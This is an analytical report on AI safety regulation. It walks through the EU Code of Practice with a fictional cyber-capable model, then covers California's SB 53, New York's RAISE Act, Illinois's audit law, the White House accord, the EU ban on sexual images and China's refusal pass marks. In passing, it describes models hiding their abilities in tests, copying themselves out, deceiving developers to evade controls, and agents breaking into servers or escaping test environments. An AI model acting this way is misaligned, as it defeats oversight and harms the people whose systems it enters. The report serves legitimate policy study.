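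In the analysis, the company combines general information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, with tests of the model itself. The Code's testing rules address several reasons why a test that finds no danger can be weak evidence. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and minimize the risk that the model hides what it can do. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the company has already assessed as safe, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

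With its safeguards removed, the fictional model takes over 14 of the 40 networks, or 35%. The company then has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows either numbers or a verbal score such as "moderate", so two companies with the same test result could report their estimates in forms that are hard to compare.

### The decision to release

A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must apply its own criteria with a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The fictional company uses a margin of ten percentage points and treats a model as tier 3 once it takes over 40% of the networks. At 35%, the model is in tier 2, and the company can release it if the safeguards are good enough.

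Outside experts make 400 attempts to get help with an attack, and 28 succeed. The safeguards stopped only 93%, so the model fails. The Code requires the company to take appropriate measures before proceeding, such as withholding the model, restricting access or improving its safeguards. The company must also repeat the assessment. It adds a second filter and limits the most dangerous functions to security professionals whose identity it has checked. In a new round of 400 attempts, 12 succeed (3%). Allowing for chance, the company calculates with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 4.8%. That meets the criterion, and the executives approve the release.

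This is a real restriction, because the company could not lawfully have claimed to follow the Code if it had released the model after the first round. But the AI Office did not have to approve anything. CSET notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but considers it critical that they decide in advance, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a release. The Code gives less protection against such adjustments than this suggests, because a signatory may update its framework as appropriate and is not expressly forbidden to raise a threshold. The signatory must record how and why the framework changed and give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days. If the company moved its tier 3 boundary from 50% to 60% shortly before a release, it would have to explain the change to the AI Office in writing.

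The company also has to protect the model from theft, since someone with a stolen copy could run it without the filters. The security rules are the most prescriptive part of the safety chapter. They define a typical outside attacker as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. They list protections such as multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and sandboxes that reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. A company may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one that anybody can already download.

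### A behavioral limit that the provider writes

The company next sends the AI Office a Model Report, which includes a specification of how the company intends the model to operate. The specification must give the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

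The fictional company specifies that the model must not enter a computer system, or help anyone else enter one, without the owner's authorization. The company wrote this behavioral limit itself. The Code requires a list of topics on which the model should refuse, but does not name any topic it must include. If the company had prohibited only attacks on hospitals and power grids, it would have completed this part of the report just as fully, although it might have had more trouble defending its decision to release the model.

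The limit also lacks the force of a legal prohibition. If the model breaks into a stranger's server, it has violated the company's specification, but the company has not automatically breached the Code, because the specification only describes what the company intends. The company must reassess the model and update its report if the break-in materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, and it must report the break-in if it is a serious incident.

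The Code comes close to a general rule of conduct when it lists "lawlessness" as a possible source of risk, meaning a model's tendency to act without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar situation would have. But the provider only has to take this tendency into account when identifying risks. Lawlessness may be especially relevant to agents, because the definition of cyber offence is mainly about models that help attackers, and an agent that breaks in without being asked seems closer to loss of control.

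In the rest of the Model Report, the company has to justify its decision in detail, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The samples can help officials check why a model got a particular score, for instance whether it failed to take over a network because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed.

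But the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. A provider that the AI Office considers is acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The AI Office may therefore see the full reasoning only when customers are already using the model. A provider must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

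Commitment 8 requires the provider to assign responsibility for all this. In the example, the heads of research and product are responsible for managing the cyber risk, because their work creates it. A chief risk officer, who does not develop products, monitors their work and conducts the risk assessments. A committee of the board oversees the whole process, and the head of internal audit tells the board whether it is adequate.

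### Incidents and records

After release, a signatory must monitor its model and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must also look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, the media and research papers. The deadline for an initial report to the AI Office depends on the harm.

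| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

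The period begins when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the provider must report even a suspicion that is reasonably likely to be correct. Suppose a gang gets around the fictional company's filters and uses the model to break into a group of hospitals. If a security firm sends the company convincing evidence on a Monday, the company must file its initial report by Saturday. If the gang had permanently disabled part of a power grid, the report would be due on Wednesday.

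The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. A company that does not yet know all this must say so. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The text allows companies to depart from the initial deadlines in exceptional circumstances.

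These deadlines are far more exact than anything in Article 55, but they start only when the provider learns of an incident, so they start later for a company with poor monitoring. The word "serious" is also open to dispute, for example when an agent enters a server without permission but does no damage. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this year's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Code does not require a separate report on a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, but providers must use near misses in their risk analysis. Patterns among near misses also belong in the report on any related incident.

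Under the final commitment, providers must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and incident records for at least five. They must also keep track of their key decisions and be able to justify their choice of methods to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticizes these limits for greatly reducing public scrutiny.

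### What the AI Office can contest

Providers must use methods that are at least "state of the art" and must find the risk "acceptable". How much of a provider's reasoning the AI Office can challenge depends largely on these two terms.

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. It ranks this above best practice, which it defines as the methods that providers accept as best at the time. This gives the AI Office a standard that the company does not set. If researchers have shown that models gain control of twice as many networks when they have more time, officials can ask why the company stopped each attempt after an hour. Saying that competitors do the same would be a weak answer.

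The AI Office could also challenge the statistics in the example. If the 40 networks are a random sample of the networks that matter, 14 successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 49%. That is just below the tier 3 boundary and well above the 40% at which the company's safety margin applies. The company allowed for chance when it tested its safeguards, but not when it tested the model's hacking ability. Since the Code requires rigorous tests and lists a large enough sample as one sign of rigor, officials would have a good argument for a bigger test before release.

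"Acceptable" is harder to contest because the Code's glossary does not define it. It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria in the framework that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which leaves the decision to the provider. But the provider has to justify its criteria, and the AI Office can challenge a bad justification. The fictional company, for example, measures the share of attempts that its safeguards stop, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 23 attempts is 1 − 0.97^23, or just over 50%. Unless the company blocks people who keep trying, its criterion is a poor measure of how many attackers will get help.

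Suppose the company corrects this and requires its safeguards to defeat 95% of persistent attackers. An official might prefer 99%, and the Code contains no figure that would settle the disagreement. The AI Office could point to the Code's recitals, the introductory statements of principle, which refer to the precautionary principle and call for the Code to be interpreted in a way that serves the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It could also argue that a company that let through one attacker in 20 had not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires, even if it had followed the Code. These are reasonable legal arguments, but the company could reply that it followed an accepted procedure and gave reasons for its figure. It is hard to predict which side a court would favor.

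Comparing providers would help, but GovAI finds that the rules leave them considerable discretion over biological risks, and that their evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Deciding what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing all involve taking a position, and Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers do not have to disclose these positions as decisions. That claim is too strong for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and keep records of other key decisions. But they can describe their choices in their own terms, and the public taxonomy Martino Lena proposes would at least make the descriptions easier to compare. The AI Office can also demand documents and run its own evaluations, so it does not have to rely entirely on what a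 provider sends.

### Making a vague duty more exact

The rules on responsibility inside a company show how such duties can become more exact without a change in the law. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify who within the company should do it. Commitment 8 requires "clear responsibilities" at all levels of the organization. The commitment's most detailed part, Measure 8.1, divides these into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describes one acceptable arrangement. The fictional company follows that arrangement in dividing work between its executives, risk officer, board committee and auditor. A signatory that adopts the arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

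Signatories allocate the responsibilities as suits their structure, and to internal auditors "if available". A large company without internal auditors could argue from this wording that it does not need any. Someone looking at the measure's purpose might reply that a company of that size has to create an audit function, since otherwise it could avoid independent checks by not hiring auditors.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It follows the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It then compares the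 measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The report is not legislation, and a provider could dispute its reading. It should still make evasion harder, because a company that departs from a published checklist will probably have to explain why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), written by researchers outside the Commission, also turns such duties into specific criteria. These include an internal audit function that can independently review risks and controls, and an executive who is responsible for the risk management process but does not own the risk. Carlucci and colleagues could not find in public documents who had the authority to narrow an AI agent's deployment. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to describe in the framework how they allocate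 responsibility, so the AI Office should be able to find out.

The AI Office is working to clarify other vague terms. The Code calls for "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications and independence they need. Organizational duties are probably the easiest to clarify, because an official can check whether a chief risk officer exists and whether that person also runs product development. To write a checklist for acceptable cyber risk, the Commission would have to decide how many successful attacks are too many, a decision the Code leaves to the provider.

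## American laws that bind developers to their own safety plans

The United States has no federal law with duties like those in Article 55, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company violates the law if it departs from its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has complied.

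The major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, but until 2026 they could usually ignore them without legal consequences. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to make developers publicly accountable for these commitments.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, and a company comes under the law when it starts a training run that it intends to be that large. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten matters:

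- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
- defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
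- protecting unreleased models from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out these processes
- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The company has to describe its thresholds, but the law does not specify where to set them or which safeguards should follow. A company might even comply with the item on third parties by describing an approach that seldom uses them.

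SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more concretely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This is close to a list of behavioral limits, but the statute uses it only to define what a company must plan for. A developer whose model commits a theft has violated SB 53 only if the developer also departed from its plan, misled the public or failed to make a required report.

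When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

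Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
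- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies its files would usually fit none of these if nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover this year's breach by an OpenAI model. The EU's Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that does not require an injury.

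Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The statute does not specify whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation or a new one every day. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

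Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Newsom had vetoed a much stricter California bill, SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that bill would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computation for a first violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

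### Who checks whether a company kept its word

SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check that the company follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does bar developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer who works on something else and notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

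New York's RAISE Act differs mainly in who enforces it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, but the final act has no whistleblower protections and omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

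The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that it gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Polk, a law firm, adds that a new office in the department will administer the act and that the attorney general can also enforce parts of it. SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to specify what a framework must contain, so California's attorney general must rely on the framework as the company wrote it. New York's regulator may be able to demand more exact plans without a new statute.

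Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

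The audit makes it harder for a company to publish a plan and then neglect it. An auditor could ask for the records of a promised test, which a journalist has no right to see. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company with low standards can therefore pass. The developer also chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

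California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a plan for a state commission to publish two sets of standards for assessments, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. If California adopts such standards, auditors could assess a model against them rather than against its developer's promises.

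### When the duties begin

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework applies before it releases a model. The framework must cover extensive internal use and the security of unreleased models, so a developer can violate the law by ignoring these parts of its plan before any customer has access. SB 53 does not, however, require a particular test before or during training. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the law as focused on deployment, which is true of the transparency report, due when a company releases a model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so that alone does not trigger a public report.

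The other two states probably set the boundary in about the same place, since DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that all three laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audit. If a model does damage before release, for example by escaping from a test environment, the outcome depends on what the developer promised about internal use. The public may see little of the evidence because the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential.

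### Laws that produce evidence

These laws could be useful even if many of the plans are poor. A legislature that does not know which limits to set can first make companies disclose how they manage risk, then write stricter rules once it has learned more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from a group of experts, called for a "trust but verify" approach. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the bill's transparency duties draw on that group's recommendations.

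*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can use later. The argument is reasonable, though one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

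*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks. Calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. The paper concludes that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. People who are wary of regulation can also support this aim. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

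SB 53 may not produce the evidence legislators need to write behavioral limits. To write a limit on unauthorized entry, for instance, a legislature would want to know how often agents try to break in, what they were doing at the time and which safeguards stopped them. SB 53 produces more information about companies' plans than about such behavior. Its incident categories exclude most near misses. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymized, aggregated annual summary, starting in January 2027. Large developers publish summaries of their assessments but, unlike signatories of the EU Code, don't have to give anyone samples of a model's outputs.

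Singer and colleagues accept that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open choice, which affects the quality of the evidence. A legislator can learn something by comparing later events with a measurable threshold that a company has published, but not much by comparing them with a promise to be careful.

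California is already considering stricter rules. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards set by the state rather than the companies, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown of a model. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

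This sequence fits the theory only partly. A transparency law came first, and proposals for firmer rules followed within 14 months of its signing. But the governor's office mainly cited dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere. SB 53 did not cover the best-known of these incidents, so the state might have reached the same conclusion from news reports without the law.

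### The incentive to promise little

A law that penalizes developers for departing from their own safety frameworks seems to reward them for writing vague ones. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a model's safeguards stop 93% of expert attempts at cyber misuse, and releases the model anyway. Whether the developer has departed from its framework depends on what it wrote there beforehand.

| Invented wording in the framework | Has the developer broken its promise? | What the attorney general would have to prove |
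|---|---|---|
| "We will not release such a model until safeguards stop 95% of expert attempts." | Yes | The test result and the release date |
| "We will apply strong safeguards before release." | Arguably | That 93% is not "strong" |
| "We consider the strength of safeguards when deciding on release." | No | That nobody considered it |

Only the developer with the most demanding promise is in clear violation, although all three released equally risky models. The third developer would have kept its promise even if its safeguards had stopped only 60% of attempts. A fixed legal minimum would remove the advantage of promising less, because it would apply to all three developers whatever they had written.

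A dispute arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) classified it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for some models with this rating, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

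OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

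Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, someone still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

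OpenAI had been more cautious when it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass the threshold on each of its three sets of cybersecurity tests. The company was still not sure that the model met its definition of "High", but applied the classification because it could not rule this out. The same caution about autonomy would have led it to add the disputed safeguards. SB 53 does not require a company to treat both kinds of uncertainty the same way.

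The case suggests that a promise has to be fairly exact before an outsider can show that a company broke it. The promise must state clearly when a safeguard applies, and there must be a way to check whether that condition has been met. OpenAI's cyber classification came close to meeting both requirements, and the two sides did not dispute it. They disagreed over a condition that OpenAI had worded loosely and could not measure well. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal use.

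Vague safety plans also carry legal risk. SB 53 protects statements about compliance if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the plan itself, so a company that sincerely misreads its own plan can still violate the law. A court might also interpret an ambiguous sentence against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies, which would give developers a reason to write precisely. Without a ruling, developers can only guess how a court would read their plans. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

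A company can also escape a promise by changing it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summarized SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not expressly require publication before the developer releases a model under the new terms. Publication still lets critics compare the two versions, which makes it embarrassing to weaken a promise just before a release.

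The low penalty weakens companies' incentive to make vague promises. If a company thinks an exact promise has a 10% chance of leading to one violation with the maximum penalty, the expected cost is $100,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Bad publicity and lawyers' fees probably matter more. But such a small penalty also won't make a company keep its promises when a delay would cost tens of millions of dollars. A higher penalty would make companies take their promises more seriously, but it would also make them more cautious about what they promise, unless the law set a minimum.

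Other rules may limit how vague a framework can be. Failing to publish a compliant document is a violation, so a company cannot omit its thresholds entirely. Signatories of the EU Code must also give the AI Office measurable capability tiers. If those tiers become public, a company that published only generalities in California may have to explain the difference.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire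 outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord has outside auditors, which SB 53 lacks, and will soon have common standards too. Those standards could reduce companies' incentive to promise little if they are specific enough for an auditor to find that a company has failed. A standard for internal controls might still cover only the company's procedures, such as who must approve a release, and not how safe the model must be. The accord is voluntary, so it carries no penalty of its own for a company that ignores it.

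State law could make some of these promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's standards into its framework, departing from them would violate the law, but a company could avoid that obligation by leaving the standards out. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might also violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

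| Rule | Who writes the criterion | Who checks it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, on ten topics that the law lists | The attorney general, with help from whistleblowers and the press | Departing from the framework, misdescribing compliance, or failing to publish or report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, though the state regulator can make rules | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Much the same as in California, with 72 hours to report incidents |
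| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (framework and audits from January 2028) | The developer | An independent auditor that the developer retains each year | Much the same as in California, plus failing to get the audit |
| White House accord | The companies at present, with common minimum standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | Outside auditors that the companies hire | Breaking a voluntary commitment, with no legal penalty under the accord |
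| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | The provider, which must justify its criteria and, under the Code, use measurable tiers for the main risks | The AI Office, with outside evaluators testing many of the models | Failing to assess and mitigate systemic risk as the Act requires, possibly even if the provider followed its own framework |

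## Laws that do limit what a model may do

Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans nine practices outright, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Eight of the bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, took effect in February 2025. The ninth has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to the models inside them. Most of them bind both the provider that puts a system on the market and the deployer, the organization or professional that uses it.

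The eight older prohibitions mostly restrict what people do with AI. Under the consolidated text in the European Union's *Prohibited AI Practices*, a city may not score residents on their social behavior if the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. A lawful system could produce the same score, so a regulator would have to look at how the city used the score.

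The ban on manipulation comes closer to a rule on an AI system's own conduct. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and a company can breach it by distorting people's behavior even without intending to. But the regulator must prove that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If a companion chatbot flatters a lonely man and he spends his savings on virtual gifts, the regulator has to show that he would not have done so without the flattery.

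Bans on uses are the norm elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no leading AI developer. Their prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so, according to the paper, enforcement has to wait until harm occurs.

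### The 2026 ban on sexual images

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the ninth ban, which applies to content an official can see or hear. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The recitals list the body parts and exclude cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. Only the person has to look real, so a lifelike nude of a real person standing on the moon would still count. Exposing more of the body in an existing intimate photograph counts as manipulation, but changing the background does not. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people who have a right under national law to make it, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

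A provider's obligations depend on the product. An app built to undress people in photographs is illegal because of its purpose, though a company may sell a system for making consensual intimate images if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A general image generator is illegal only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the forbidden output and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The output must also be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification.

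One forbidden image therefore doesn't prove a breach. Suppose a user finds an odd prompt that gets past a generator's filters. The provider has probably complied if the filters were state of the art and it closes the gap promptly, but probably hasn't if the prompt spreads and still works a month later. ComplexDiscovery (2026) calls this a "conditional ban", which seems right, and the condition depends partly on a judgment about safeguards much like the one the AI Office makes under the Code of Practice. The regulation requires safeguards to "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, but it sets no maximum failure rate or test protocol. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for the same disputes as "acceptable" does in the Code.

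The ban is still much firmer than Article 55. The legislature specified the forbidden output, so a provider cannot define the risk more narrowly in its own paperwork. An official can also test a public product by typing requests into it, and if one request produces the forbidden output ten times in a row, that is good evidence that the output is reproducible.

A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output is not a breach. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is therefore dealt with under criminal law, not the Act. The company whose app made this easy may face the Act's highest tier of fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

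The ban took effect too recently to have a track record. According to Paul, Weiss, a law firm, the European Commission, the Irish Data Protection Commission and two British regulators had already opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualized images, so they did not need the new ban to start. The AI Office will enforce it against companies that build both the model and the product, and against AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, but many governments were slow to set them up. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point.

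EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are real but objects that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing Article 5. This procedural complaint is fair. The haste also suggests that legislators can agree on a limit quickly when they all recognize the harm immediately.

### China's pass marks

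China has gone furthest in testing what models produce. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard builds on a technical document from February 2024 and is mainly for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. It supports the authorities' work in registering and testing these services. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and other developers helped draft it.

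The standard lists 31 risks that define forbidden content, in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services such as medical information. Some entries are fairly concrete, such as disclosing trade secrets. Others, such as "harming the national image", amount to political censorship and could cover almost anything. A state can enforce such vague terms if its officials decide what they mean, but developers then have to guess, and it is usually safest for them to restrict the model's output further. The list has no separate entry for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

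The test itself is much more exact than the list.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable output | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of outputs contain none of the risks |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 questions covering the 17 risks in the first two groups | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
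| Refusal of legitimate questions | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The last row discourages developers from making models that refuse anything remotely risky. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the second test but fail the third.

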